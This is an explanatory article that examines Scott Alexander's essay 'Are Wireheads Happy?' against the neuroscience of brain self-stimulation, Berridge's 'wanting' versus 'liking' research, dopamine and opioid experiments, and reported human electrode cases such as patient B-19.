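# "Are Wireheads Happy?": wanting and liking in electrical self-stimulation of the brain

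## The post and its argument

In *Are wireheads happy?* (2010), the psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander, then writing as Yvain on the forum LessWrong, asked whether a person or animal that keeps switching on an electrode in its own brain enjoys it. Researchers call this behaviour self-stimulation. The animal presses a lever, or the person a button, to send a current through a wire into the brain. Wireheading is a broader, more informal term for stimulating the brain's reward systems directly, without the events that normally activate them. Alexander answered that wireheads may not be happy, because the brain systems that make us pursue a thing are partly separate from those that make us enjoy it. Dozens of later LessWrong posts and comments link to the essay.

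Wireheads look happy, because they press the switch again and again and protest when someone takes it away. Alexander sets aside what happiness ultimately is and whether a life without struggle could contain it, and asks only whether these people and animals are having fun. Neuroscientists have asked the same question. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* asks how anyone knows that subjects stimulate these regions because they like the feeling.

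### How the "pleasure centres" got their name

The discovery was an accident. Late in 1953 James Olds, a psychologist with a new Harvard doctorate and almost no experience of brain surgery, was working at McGill University in Montreal. He wanted to stimulate the reticular formation, a midbrain region involved in sleep and waking, in rats. Peter Milner, a graduate student in the same laboratory, taught him to implant electrodes. In *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, Norgren (2015) credits the discovery to "a happy convergence of ineptitude and insight". The electrode in Olds's first rat ended up in the forebrain, well forward of its target.

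Olds let this rat wander in an open enclosure and gave it a short burst of current whenever it entered one particular corner. It kept going back. In a 1956 account reprinted in Thompson's *James Olds* (1999), Olds recalls that he and his colleagues first took the behaviour for curiosity. By the second day they could steer the rat almost anywhere by giving it a small shock for each step in the right direction. They then starved it for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped maze with food at both ends and the current halfway down one arm. The rat stopped where the current was and never went on to the food.

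For their published experiments, Olds and Milner (1954) used a Skinner box, a small cage with a lever, which Milner built because the laboratory did not own one. Each press sent current to the rat's brain. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the lever was live for three hours, then dead for thirty minutes. Olds and Milner counted the 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed at least once. If a rat pressed more with the current on, they classed the stimulated site as rewarding; if it pressed less, they classed the site as punishing. At many sites the current made no difference. The best results came from the septal area, a region near the midline just above the hypothalamus.

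The first rat in the box learned to stimulate itself in two to five minutes, and then did so about once every five seconds. Later animals went much faster. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reports that rats press the pedal five times an hour or less once they have found that it does nothing. When the pedal delivered current, the rate depended on the electrode's location: about 200 presses an hour at the front of the forebrain, 400 to 1,100 in the anterior hypothalamus, often around 5,000 in the posterior hypothalamus, and as many as 7,000 in part of the midbrain. Rewarding sites were also common. Of 76 electrodes that Olds placed more or less at random in the midbrain and forebrain, 36 produced repeated self-stimulation and 11 produced avoidance.

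Colleagues doubted that the rats were seeking the stimulation. An agitated rat in a small box with a large pedal might press it whatever it was trying to do, or each stimulation might leave a kind of itch that the next one relieved. Olds (1970), in *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, answers both doubts with maze experiments. Rats ran to the goal without errors first thing in the morning, a full day after their last stimulation, when any itch should have worn off. They also crossed a floor that shocked their feet, tolerating about four times as much pain as hungry rats would for food. (In 1958 Olds had estimated that the drive was, in some cases, at least twice as strong as a day's hunger.) Rats that had only 45 minutes a day to eat spent that time on brain stimulation instead, and would have starved if the experimenter had not intervened.

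This is good evidence that the current works as a reward, and it refutes the objections about agitation and itching. But all of these tests, including the rat's running speed, measure how hard an animal will pursue the current. They don't separately measure how the current feels when it arrives.

Psychologists of the time treated "reinforcement" and "reward" as synonyms, Norgren explains, and reward meant pleasure, so an animal's pursuit of the current was taken as a sign of pleasure. Olds and Milner had been careful in 1954, calling the sites "rewarding in the sense that the experimental animal will stimulate itself". Two years later, Olds presented the finding to the public in a Scientific American article titled *Pleasure Centers in the Brain* (1956). Even there, he described the pressing rate as a measure of the strength of the animal's "desire" (his quotation marks), which is close to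 the point Alexander made 54 years later. The association of reward with pleasure has lasted. *Peter Marshall Milner*, an obituary from the Society for Neuroscience, describes the rats as seeking the current "as though it was rewarding or pleasurable".

Olds also had a theoretical reason to talk about pleasure. The leading theory of motivation held that animals act only to relieve discomfort such as hunger or pain, but his rats were well fed and still worked to get stimulation. He took this as support for the older view that animals pursue pleasure as well as avoid pain. The rats are strong evidence against the relief theory, but their behaviour doesn't settle whether the stimulation felt pleasant, and there is little early evidence on that. Olds recalled in 1970 that his first rat had "an excited and happy look", but he was joking about having learned the language of rats, and his 1956 account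 doesn't mention the look. Cats provide a better clue, because purring is an expression rather than a form of pursuit. Norgren mentions that in 1936 Erna and Frederic Gibbs stimulated more than 400 sites in cats' brains and got purring from three, all in the posterior lateral hypothalamus, the area where Olds later found the highest pressing rates and lowest thresholds in rats. But three sites in another species are weak evidence, and cats also purr when they are hurt.

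The word "wirehead" comes from the fiction of Larry Niven, whose story "The Organleggers" appeared in Galaxy in January 1969 and was later renamed "Death by Ecstasy", according to SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025). The story opens with a dead man grinning in an armchair.

### "Wanting" and "liking"

Alexander's distinction comes from Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, who puts "wanting" and "liking" in quotation marks when he means brain processes rather than the everyday senses of conscious desire and felt pleasure. "Wanting", or incentive salience, is the process that makes a reward, or a cue for it, attractive and worth pursuing, whether or not one consciously desires it. "Liking" is the brain's pleasure reaction to a reward, conscious or not, which researchers measure by behaviour or neural activity. Berridge Lab's *Neuroscience of Liking and Wanting*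 describes methods for isolating "wanting" from "liking" and from learning, since an ordinary reward engages all three at once.

Dopamine is a signalling chemical whose release in the brain's reward pathways strongly affects "wanting". Opioids are morphine-like chemicals, some made by the brain and some given as drugs. They can raise "liking" at certain sites in the brain and "wanting" at many more.

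Alexander uses "wanting" and "liking" more loosely than Berridge does, applying them both to circuits in rats and to his own feelings about a snack. That does little harm in a short essay, but the title question is about felt pleasure, while the rat experiments measure "liking". Using those experiments to answer the question requires assuming that the reactions scientists can score go along with what the animal feels.

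### The argument in steps

Laid out in order, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Wireheads keep pressing the switch and object when they lose it, and such persistent pursuit shows that they want the current. (Observation, with a short and fairly safe inference from behaviour to motive.)
2. Wanting and liking usually go together, but they can separate. (The first half is common observation. The second is a hypothesis, and the next two steps are the support for it.)
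3. Everyday life has cases of both kinds: things people pursue without enjoying them more, and things they enjoy without pursuing them. (Observation, mostly of Alexander by himself.)
4. Experiments on rats have changed "wanting" and "liking" separately, which gives the separation a basis in the brain. (Neuroscience.)
5. A brain can produce "wanting" more easily than "liking". (Neuroscience.)
6. So a wirehead may only want the current to continue, and get no happiness from it. (Inference.)

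For his everyday cases, Alexander looks for desires that experience fails to correct, where someone gets a thing, sees that it is not so great, and wants it just as much the next day. Ordinary disappointment is not enough, he points out, because the person may simply have misjudged the thing beforehand. Smoking is one of his candidates. Smokers may enjoy cigarettes and dread withdrawal, but he doubts that the two together explain how hard it is to quit.

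His own example is a can of Pringles. He prefers dozens of other foods, and on most days he has no desire for Pringles. After he eats one, his motivation for a second "goes through the roof", but his opinion of the taste doesn't change. The opposite case is a novel he tried to write. He loved every second of the writing but never got past the second chapter, because he could not make himself sit down and start. He also puts off long walks, yoga and reading fiction, even though he knows he will enjoy them.

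When the experimenters cut the current, Olds's first Skinner-box rat pressed about seven times and went to sleep. After one free shock, which Olds called an hors d'oeuvre, it started pressing again. The rat's sleep is hard to square with Alexander's opening remark that wireheads get upset when the stimulation stops and will do anything to get it back. Its return to pressing fits his larger argument well, because a taste of the reward seems to have revived the pursuit, rather as one Pringle can make a person want more. But the maze rats ran for the current each morning without any free sample, so the desire did not always need reviving.

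Neither of Alexander's stories is enough to establish his conclusion. He still enjoyed the Pringles as much as before while his desire for them rose, whereas an unhappy wirehead would have strong desire with little or no enjoyment. People can also put off an activity they enjoy because its first five minutes are unpleasant, which could also explain the story about the novel. The stories make the distinction between wanting and liking familiar, but someone who doubted it would need laboratory evidence.

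### Where the neuroscience in the post comes from

Alexander supports the laboratory steps with two quotations. He credits the first to wireheading.com, a website about the subject and not a scientific publication. The passage assigns desire to dopamine and pleasure to opioids, but qualifies this with "some investigators believe" and "on this analysis". In his next sentence, Alexander states without qualification that dopamine activates the wanting system and opioids the liking system. Macmillan's textbook section *12-6 Reward* instead presents the division as a proposal by Terry Robinson and Berridge.

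The post does not attribute its second quotation. The words match a statement by Berridge in a University of Michigan press release of 1 March 2007, *Why "wanting" and "liking" something simultaneously is overwhelming* (2007). Berridge explains that pleasure is relatively hard for a brain to generate because several opioid sites have to act together, while desire can arise through several pathways. The release announced an experiment by Kyle Smith and Berridge in which an opioid drug raised both "wanting" and "liking" in rats. Alexander's own source therefore already contained evidence that pairing one chemical with one system was too simple. His reading list also includes newspaper and magazine articles on dopamine and a few journal papers, but he bases his argument on these two passages.

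Berridge's remark about ease turns a general possibility into a worry about wireheads in particular. If pleasure needs several sites working together and desire needs only one pathway, a single wire seems more likely to produce desire than pleasure. That is a reasonable guess, but Berridge was describing how opioids act, and an electrode is a cruder tool than a drug. Olds estimated that his electrodes fired cells at least half a millimetre from the tip, and raising the current extended that distance. A wire could therefore stimulate cells for "wanting", for "liking" or for both, depending on where the surgeon put it.

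The conclusion therefore has to be that wireheads may not be happy. Alexander puts it a little more strongly, telling the reader that after finding a black-market brain surgeon "you'll end up not even being happy", before he turns to what this would mean for utility and for the economists' idea of revealed preference. The quotation he relies on is milder: sometimes a brain likes the rewards it wants, and other times it only wants them. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015) are also cautious, listing the classic pleasure electrodes among the doubtful candidates for generating pleasure. This doesn't show that every electrode fails to give pleasure, and some patients have reported enjoying theirs. But a high pressing rate, even 7,000 an hour, cannot establish whether the stimulation is pleasant.

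## How "wanting" and "liking" were separated in rats

Lever pressing measures a rat's pursuit of a reward. Berridge needed a measure of pleasure that doesn't depend on pursuit, so he used the rat's facial expressions. In a taste reactivity test, a thin tube through the rat's cheek delivers a sweet or bitter solution into its mouth. The rat tastes the solution without seeking it out or deciding to drink, and the experimenter films its reaction.

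*Desire and Dread from the Nucleus Accumbens* describes how "liking" and "disliking" are scored. The rat stands on a transparent floor, and an angled mirror underneath reflects its mouth into a camera. A pump delivers one millilitre of solution over a minute. An observer who doesn't know which drug the rat has received then reviews the video in slow motion, frame by frame where necessary. Rhythmic or sideways tongue protrusions and paw licks count as "liking". Gapes, head shakes, face washing, flailing forelimbs and chin rubs count as "disliking". Ordinary mouth movements and passive dribbling count as neither.

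Researchers read a protruding tongue as a sign of pleasure partly because newborn human babies, monkeys and apes react in similar ways, licking their lips at sugar and gaping at bitter tastes. The rat's reactions also vary with its condition, much as human enjoyment does. A hungry rat shows more "liking" for the same sugar than a full one, so the score doesn't depend only on how sweet the liquid is.

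Facial reactions to taste don't require much of a brain. Rats still lick and gape after a surgeon has disconnected the brainstem from everything above it, and babies born without most of the forebrain make similar faces. Few people would infer felt pleasure from these reactions alone. Berridge's definition allows for this, since "liking" need not be conscious. In an intact rat, drugs in the forebrain can change the reactions, so they reflect more than a brainstem reflex. Inferring what the rat feels still relies on an analogy with humans, who can report their feelings, but the analogy is reasonable and nobody has a better one for rats.

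Measures of "wanting", such as grams eaten, lever presses and running speed, are easier to collect. But an animal may eat more because the food tastes better, so extra eating points to "wanting" alone only if the animal's facial reactions to food have not changed.

### Hedonic hotspots

Berridge's group found such cases by injecting tiny amounts of DAMGO, a drug that acts on the same opioid receptors as morphine, into the nucleus accumbens, a structure near the base of the forebrain. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* summarises the results for one part of it, the medial shell. In a patch of about one cubic millimetre, which Berridge calls a hedonic hotspot, DAMGO tripled the "liking" reactions to sugar. It reduced them in a similar-sized patch further back and did not change them elsewhere in the medial shell. Yet at every site, including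 those where "liking" fell, the rats ate two to eight times as much as usual.

That separates "wanting" from "liking" with only one drug in one small structure. A second hotspot lies in the rear third of the ventral pallidum, which receives much of the output of the nucleus accumbens. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, published in 2026, adds another in a neighbouring part of the forebrain.

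### The 2007 experiment

In the University of Michigan study that Alexander's post describes, Kyle Smith and Berridge tested whether the hotspots in the accumbens and the pallidum depend on each other. They fitted each rat with tubes into the mouth and into both structures on both sides of the brain. Each rat received a different combination of injections on each of five test days. Four combinations put DAMGO into one structure and either naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, or an inactive fluid into the other. The fifth put inactive fluid into both.

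Half an hour after the injections came a one-minute sugar test, and then ninety minutes with ordinary chow. The order mattered, because a rat with a full stomach would have shown less "liking" for the sugar. The statistics correspond to about 16 rats in each condition. These were the averages, with "about" marking figures worked out from the published percentages:

| Injection in accumbens | Injection in pallidum | "Liking" reactions to sugar | Chow eaten |
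|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive fluid | Inactive fluid | 21 | 1.1 g |
| DAMGO | Inactive fluid | 29 | 3.4 g |
| DAMGO | Naloxone | about 17 | 2.8 g |
| Inactive fluid | DAMGO | 31 | 4.2 g |
| Naloxone | DAMGO | about 20 | about 1.9 g |

Injecting DAMGO into the accumbens tripled eating and raised the average "liking" score by 37%. The University of Michigan press release described the increase in "liking" as a doubling, which is true only for the rats whose injections landed inside the hotspot. The drug had no effect on mouth movements in the ten seconds before the sugar arrived, so it did not simply make the rats move their tongues.

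Naloxone in the pallidum then removed the extra "liking" but left most of the extra eating. The rats still ate about two and a half times their normal amount, though their reactions to sugar were no stronger than on a day without drugs. Berridge drew on this result when he said in the press release that the brain is "more stingy with mechanisms for pleasure than for desire".

In the reverse experiment, when Smith and Berridge put DAMGO into the pallidum and naloxone into the accumbens, the extra "liking" and the extra eating both disappeared. The drop in eating was statistically borderline, and reached the usual threshold only when they left out one unusual rat. So the drug could increase "liking" only if opioid receptors were working in both places, but it could increase eating as long as they were working in the accumbens. The experiment never produced more "liking" without more eating.

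To trace the circuits, Smith and Berridge gave the same drugs to other rats, killed them 75 minutes later and stained slices of their brains for Fos, a protein that many neurons make after a burst of activity. DAMGO in either hotspot raised Fos in the other, which is consistent with a loop between them. DAMGO also raised Fos in the lateral hypothalamus, a region long associated with feeding, when injected into the accumbens but not the pallidum. The hypothalamus is therefore a good candidate for a route to eating that bypasses the pallidum, though the staining can't show whether the active cells caused the eating.

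The main result has two weaknesses. Naloxone in the pallidum halved eating in two rats and doubled it in two others, and with so few animals the experiment could easily have missed a moderate overall drop. Smith and Berridge also measured "liking" with sugar and "wanting" with chow, so they compared reactions to two different foods. Neither problem seems to overturn the result, because the earlier map of the accumbens shows the same pattern without any blocking drug.

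### Where the post goes wrong

Alexander's summary contains several mistakes, most of which make the separation look neater than it was. The researchers disabled neither circuit, though he writes that they could "knock out either circuit without affecting the other". Naloxone removed the "liking" that DAMGO had added, and the rats kept licking at roughly the normal rate. No rat in the behavioural tests received naloxone without DAMGO, so the experiment couldn't show what happens to eating when ordinary pleasure is gone.

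In the post, rats without the "liking" system eat "exactly as much of the food". In the experiment, the rats ate far more than usual because they were still under the influence of an appetite-raising drug. The post also mentions an MRI scan in which the pleasure areas did not show up, and rats that enjoy food without being motivated to seek it. The experiment used no scanner and included no such rats.

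The press release that Alexander quotes describes the blocking injection and the Fos staining correctly, so the errors didn't come from there. He may have relied on a summary at wireheading.com, which he lists as his source for the study.

The more consequential mistake is pairing dopamine only with "wanting" and opioids only with "liking", which the DAMGO results contradict. Berridge (2009), in *‘Liking’ and ‘wanting’ food rewards*, published a year before the post, includes both opioid circuits and dopamine among the brain's "wanting" systems. The claim about dopamine has held up much better.

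### Removing dopamine and adding it

Alexander's claim about knocking out "wanting" does fit another set of rats. In work published in 1998, Berridge and Terry Robinson used a toxin to destroy dopamine neurons, removing up to 99% of the dopamine in the accumbens and the neighbouring striatum. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, even with food available. They still showed normal "liking" reactions when sugar reached their tongues. They could even learn to dislike a sweet taste paired with illness, and their facial reactions to it changed accordingly.

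This was hard to reconcile with the dominant theory of the 1980s, that dopamine was the brain's pleasure chemical. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, recall that the theory had misled them too. They knew that repeated use of a drug like cocaine can make the dopamine system more reactive for months or years. But if dopamine caused pleasure, addicts whose systems had changed this way should enjoy their drugs more and more, which didn't match what was known of addiction. The puzzle was resolved once they took dopamine to produce "wanting", because the drug could then become more "wanted" in vulnerable people without becoming more liked. Alexander's smokers would be an example.

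One objection is that the starving rats had a movement problem. Dopamine loss causes Parkinson's disease in people, and an animal that struggles to start any action will not walk to its dish, however much it wants the food. This is a fair objection to the depletion experiments taken alone, but it is much weaker against experiments that raise dopamine.

In 2003 Susana Peciña, Berridge and colleagues tested mutant mice that clear dopamine slowly and so have about 70% more of it between their neurons. These mice ate and drank more than normal mice. In a runway with a sweet reward at the end, they left the start box sooner, paused less and took a more direct path to the goal. But their facial reactions to sugar were no more positive than those of normal mice. The mice fit Alexander's argument in that they pursued a reward harder without showing signs of enjoying it more. However, they still showed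 normal "liking", just as Alexander still enjoyed his Pringles, so they are not an example of an unhappy wirehead.

Janbandhu, Leung and colleagues (2026), in *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating*, review the later evidence and reach roughly the conclusion these experiments suggest. Stimulating opioid receptors in the accumbens increases both "liking" and neurons' responses to reward cues. Stimulating dopamine there strengthens the response to cues but does not change "liking". They recommend treating the division of labour between opioids and dopamine as "a difference in degree and relative specialization".

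Opioid drugs are also a test case for the addiction theory, since some researchers argue that people and animals can take them compulsively without involvement of the dopamine system. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, answer yes, but acknowledge that this is controversial.

### Dopamine as a learning signal

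Many neuroscientists would describe dopamine's job differently. On their account it reports errors in prediction, and the brain uses the report to learn. The usual formula is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at this moment, $V(s)$ is the future reward the animal expects from situation $s$, and $\gamma$ is a number between zero and one that makes later rewards count for less. The error $\delta_t$ is positive when things turn out better than expected, negative when worse, and zero when as predicted. Wolfram Schultz's recordings from monkeys match the formula closely. Dopamine neurons fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. After the monkeys had learned that a signal predicted the juice, the neurons fired at the signal instead of the juice. If the juice then failed to come, they briefly stopped firing.

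On the learning account, dopamine affects behaviour only through learning, so extra dopamine should change behaviour only after the animal has had a new experience to learn from. If dopamine instead produces "wanting" directly, as Berridge proposes, extra dopamine should make a familiar cue more attractive at once.

Cindy Wyvell and Berridge tested this in 2000. Their rats had learned to press a lever for sugar and had learned separately that a certain cue meant free sugar. No sugar came during the test, so the rats could not learn anything new about its value. Amphetamine in the accumbens, which releases dopamine there, made them press far more during the cue, but in a separate test it did not increase their "liking" of sugar. Mice that cannot make dopamine provide similar evidence. They did badly at a simple task, but a retest a day later showed that they had learned it, so they seem to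 have lacked the motivation to perform it.

These results don't rule out a role for dopamine in learning. When later experimenters used light to switch on rats' dopamine neurons at the moment of a reward, the rats learned about cues they would otherwise have ignored. Dopamine probably contributes to both wanting and learning, and may affect effort and attention too.

The dispute doesn't much affect the question about wireheads, because neither account equates dopamine with pleasure. An electrode that set off dopamine neurons might make the lever intensely attractive, or it might signal that each press had gone better than expected, even after thousands of presses. Either would keep the rat pressing. To find out whether it also enjoys the current, researchers have to look at its face, as Berridge and Elliot Valenstein did in 1991.

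### Drugs and pleasure in people

People can report what they feel, which ought to settle what rats' faces leave open. So far the drug studies don't agree.

In *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism*, Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger (2018) gave volunteers naloxone and showed them erotic pictures and symbols of reward such as money. The drug reduced people's pleasure in the pictures more than in the symbols. It also reduced activity in several reward-related brain regions when the reward appeared, but not while people were waiting for it. We would expect this if opioids contribute to enjoyment itself.

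*Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity*, a randomised, placebo-controlled trial from 2021, found almost the reverse. Naltrexone, a longer-acting relative of naloxone, reduced how much people wanted rewards but not how much they liked them. Amisulpride, which blocks dopamine receptors, had no robust effect on either. The naltrexone result is less surprising given that opioids drove eating in rats across a much wider area than the hotspots. The amisulpride result is harder to explain, but failing to find an effect with one drug is weak evidence that dopamine does nothing.

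Laura Ferreri and colleagues reported a more direct challenge in 2019. Volunteers listened to music after taking levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, and on another day after taking risperidone, which blocks dopamine receptors. They enjoyed the music more on levodopa than on risperidone, and were willing to spend more money on it. Berridge would predict the difference in spending, but not the difference in enjoyment if dopamine has nothing to do with pleasure.

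Several explanations could reconcile this with the rat results. Much of the pleasure of music lies in waiting for the next phrase, so a drug that sharpens anticipation could make music more enjoyable without changing the brain's reaction to a sweet taste. Risperidone also acts on serotonin, and a pill reaches the entire brain, whereas Smith and Berridge targeted a cubic millimetre. But these are explanations after the fact. The rat experiments show that dopamine can increase pursuit while "liking" of sugar stays the same, but not that raising dopamine never adds to human enjoyment. Ferreri's listeners are a reason to think that it sometimes does.

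## What the electrodes do in rats and in people

Alexander's post describes one experiment, in which rats received drugs and food, and applies the result to people and animals who press a switch to stimulate their brains electrically. An electrode is much less selective than a drug, so this step needs separate evidence, but the post reports no electrode experiment.

### Electrodes that make rats eat

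Stimulating the lateral hypothalamus can make a rat eat for as long as the current is on. Margules and Olds (1962), in *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats*, tested rats with electrodes there for both feeding and self-stimulation. Every rat that ate in response to the current also pressed at a high rate to get it, and depriving the rats of food often made them press much more.

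This is odd, because if the current makes a rat hungry, and hunger is unpleasant, the rat should leave the lever alone. Perhaps the current makes food taste better, so the rat eats for pleasure and presses the lever for something similar. Or perhaps it produces "wanting", which attaches to whichever is present, food or the lever. Berridge and Kringelbach (2008), in *Affective neuroscience of pleasure*, point out that such electrodes often make animals drink or mate as well. That fits the second explanation better, since nicer-tasting food would not explain the mating.

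Berridge and Valenstein tested the first explanation in 1991, using the taste reactivity method. The current did not increase "liking". The rats' reactions during stimulation were more aversive than hedonic, even though the same electrodes made them eat voraciously.

This is the closest thing to a direct test of Alexander's claim, and it supports him. But it measured the rats' pleasure in a taste during stimulation, and a wirehead's pleasure, if there is any, would be in the current itself. Someone may enjoy a warm bath without finding that soup tastes any better. It is also unclear whether a current alone could be pleasant. Berridge's group thinks of pleasure as a gloss that the brain adds to a sensation, and Smith, Mahler and colleagues, in *Hedonic Hotspots*, leave open whether the brain can produce that gloss without a sensation.

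Researchers have looked for signs of pleasure that don't involve taste. Jurgens and colleagues suggested that the calls monkeys make during rewarding brain stimulation express positive emotion (cited in Berridge, 2003, *Pleasures of the brain*). The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp made a similar case for the ultrasonic chirps rats make when they play or when a person tickles them. But rats also chirp just before an expected reward and when one invades another's territory, so a chirping rat may be eager or agitated rather than happy.

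A choice experiment described by Pallikaras and Shizgal (2022), in *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, is more informative about the desire. Thirsty rats received some free stimulation and then chose between two arms of a maze, one leading to water and the other to more current. They chose the current when the delay before the choice was short or absent, and the water when it was long. The current seems to create a desire for more of itself, much as one free shock sent Olds's sleeping rat back to its lever, and that desire then fades. The memory of a pleasure could fade too, but it is less obvious why it would fade enough for the rats to choose water so soon.

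### Whether the current works through dopamine

The claim that electrodes switch on dopamine neurons is the weak point in the argument that wireheads have only "wanting" because dopamine produces "wanting".

Dopamine affects self-stimulation. Rats on amphetamine, which releases dopamine, will work at a given rate for weaker stimulation. Rats on pimozide, which blocks dopamine receptors, need stronger stimulation, and the two drugs cancel out when given together. But the current does not easily excite dopamine neurons directly. In the medial forebrain bundle, the tract through the lateral hypothalamus where rats press the lever most eagerly, dopamine fibres are thin and lack the fatty insulation called myelin, so they respond only to strong currents. Measurements of how fast the rewarding signal travels and how quickly the fibres recover between pulses suggest that insulated fibres containing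 no dopamine carry the signal. For nearly forty years, the standard account was that the current excites these insulated fibres, which then excite dopamine neurons, which produce the reward.

Peter Shizgal's group at Concordia University in Montreal tested this account by leaving out the first stage. In *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage in the final common path* (2020), Trujillo-Pisanty, Conover and colleagues made the dopamine neurons of seven rats sensitive to light and let the rats earn flashes by holding down a lever. They varied the flash frequency, which sets the strength of the reward, and how long the rats had to hold the lever. Then they measured the share of time each rat spent working, with and without a drug that slows the removal of dopamine.

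Their model assumes that reward grows with the firing of the stimulated neurons and then levels off:

$$R = K\,\frac{F^{g}}{F^{g} + F_{h}^{g}}$$

Here $R$ is the intensity of the reward, $F$ is the firing rate, $K$ is the maximum reward, $F_h$ is the firing rate that gives half that maximum, and $g$ sets how steeply the curve rises. A drug that makes each pulse more effective lowers the frequency at which the rat gets half the maximum reward. A drug that raises $K$, makes holding the lever feel like less effort, or makes grooming and resting less attractive increases how long the rat will hold the lever for a reward. By varying both the frequency and the required holding time, the experimenters could separate the first effect from the others.

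With light stimulation, the drug lowered the frequency that six of the seven rats needed and made all seven willing to work longer for the reward. The time they would work rose by less than a fifth in one rat and more than doubled in another. In an earlier experiment with electrical stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle, the same drug made most rats willing to work longer but did not reliably lower the frequency that any of them needed. If the electrical reward had to pass through dopamine neurons, boosting their output should have made each electrical pulse more effective too. Trujillo-Pisanty and colleagues conclude that there are two parallel routes to reward, one through dopamine neurons and one around them, that later join.

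Seven rats is a small sample, and the argument uses a model to compare two separate experiments. It has some independent support, since according to Pallikaras and Shizgal the series account also fits poorly with older experiments that destroyed most of the forebrain endings of dopamine neurons. The current does excite dopamine neurons indirectly, and dopamine changes how hard a rat will work for the current, but much of the reward may take another route. An electrode therefore does more than switch on dopamine "wanting".

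This doesn't show that the second route produces pleasure, since the experiments measured only how long a rat would hold a lever. An earlier finding by Shizgal's group doesn't show that stimulation is pleasurable either. Rats can compare electrical stimulation with sugar in the mouth, and they value the two together more than either one alone. Their brains must put both on some common scale, but it could be a scale of how much each is worth pursuing rather than how pleasant it is.

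### Patient B-19

People can say what a current feels like. The best-known person to do so is a man whom the psychiatrist Robert Heath of Tulane University called B-19. He was 24, with a history of epilepsy, depression and drug use. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* gives the details from one of Heath's 1972 papers. Heath put electrodes in several parts of B-19's brain, including the septal area, and gave him a push-button unit for limited periods. B-19 stimulated his septal area 1,200 times on one occasion, 1,500 on another and 900 on a third, and protested each time Heath's team took the unit away. The 1,200 presses took three hours, or about one every nine seconds, a slower rate than that of the first rat in Olds and Milner's box.

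The experiment was an abuse. B-19 was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part, which makes it hard to call his consent free. He was gay, and Heath was trying to make him heterosexual. Heath showed him a heterosexual film and later paid a prostitute to have sex with him in a curtained room while the team stimulated his brain. Heath declared the treatment a success, though a later review of his work cast doubt on that.

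Heath wrote that the stimulation gave B-19 "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth (goodwill)", along with sexual arousal and a compulsion to masturbate. Berridge and Kringelbach doubt that it gave him pleasure. They note that Heath never quotes B-19 exclaiming that it felt nice, that the electrode aroused him without bringing him to orgasm, and that it made him want more sex and more button pressing instead of satisfying him. They suggest that it caused "wanting". A person in that state might say that life had suddenly become more attractive and might press the button again and again without getting much pleasure from it.

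That would explain the pressing, the alertness and perhaps the goodwill. It fits less well with pleasure, the first item on Heath's list. The lack of quotations is weak evidence against pleasure, because Heath was summarising, and doctors often report what patients feel without quoting them. Sexual arousal is also often pleasant without orgasm. The other 1972 paper on the case, Moan and Heath's *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, even more plainly lists pleasure and euphoria among the states that B-19 reported and the researchers observed. BLTC's *Dr Robert Heath*, an advocacy page, quotes that paper as describing "an almost overwhelming euphoria and elation".

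A better reason for doubt is that Heath is the only source for all of this. He planned to use the pleasure of stimulation to make heterosexual sex attractive, so he needed the pleasure to be real, and his patient depended on him. Valenstein, the neuropsychologist who later worked with Berridge on the feeding electrodes, accused Heath of working without proper controls and of "reading what he wanted into the data". Even so, the only testimony we have is that B-19 felt pleasure. He probably felt some, along with an urge to press that the pleasure did nothing to satisfy.

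### A compulsion that made life worse

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a second case, a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode to treat chronic pain. It was in a part of the right thalamus that relays bodily sensation. She soon found that it also produced erotic sensations, which were strongest when she kept the current at three quarters of its maximum and added short bursts at full power.

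At the worst stage she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic sore on the fingertip she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device to increase the current. At times she begged others to restrict her access to it, but each time she soon demanded it back. She kept stimulating herself despite episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat. Stimulation in the clinic caused weakness and loss of feeling down her left side, raised her stress hormones and made her extremely thirsty. She described an undercurrent of anxiety along with the erotic feelings. Over the last two years covered by the report, she used the device compulsively, had frequent anxiety attacks and feelings of unreality, and was almost completely inactive.

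Berridge and Kringelbach stress the patient's thirst and anxiety and find no "evidence of distinct pleasure sensations", which overstates their case. They quote the remark that she had no orgasm, but in the sentence before it the doctors call the erotic effect a "pleasurable response", though this is their word rather than the patient's. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) reproduces the whole passage.

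She may also have been pressing for relief. Berridge notes that an act can be reinforcing without any positive feeling if it removes an unpleasant state, and she had an electrode because she was in pain. Her pleas for restriction show that she wanted more stimulation than she thought was good for her, but she may still have enjoyed it, since people also ask for help giving up things they enjoy. Still, of all these patients she comes closest to Alexander's unhappy wirehead, because her life with the current was miserable even though the current was apparently pleasant, at least early on.

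### Patients who enjoyed the current

Nine years before the B-19 papers, Heath (1963) concluded in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, a study of two patients, that patients will stimulate some brain regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. This is valuable support for Alexander because Heath was keen to find pleasure and could ask his subjects about it.

José Delgado, another pioneer of brain implants, collected many of the early human reports. In *Toward a Psychocivilized Society* (1969), he describes a man with narcolepsy who carried a small stimulator for 17 weeks that counted his presses for each of several brain sites. The man used the septal button most. He said it made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one and often felt impatient and anxious. The button also greatly relieved his narcolepsy, which gave him another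 reason to press it.

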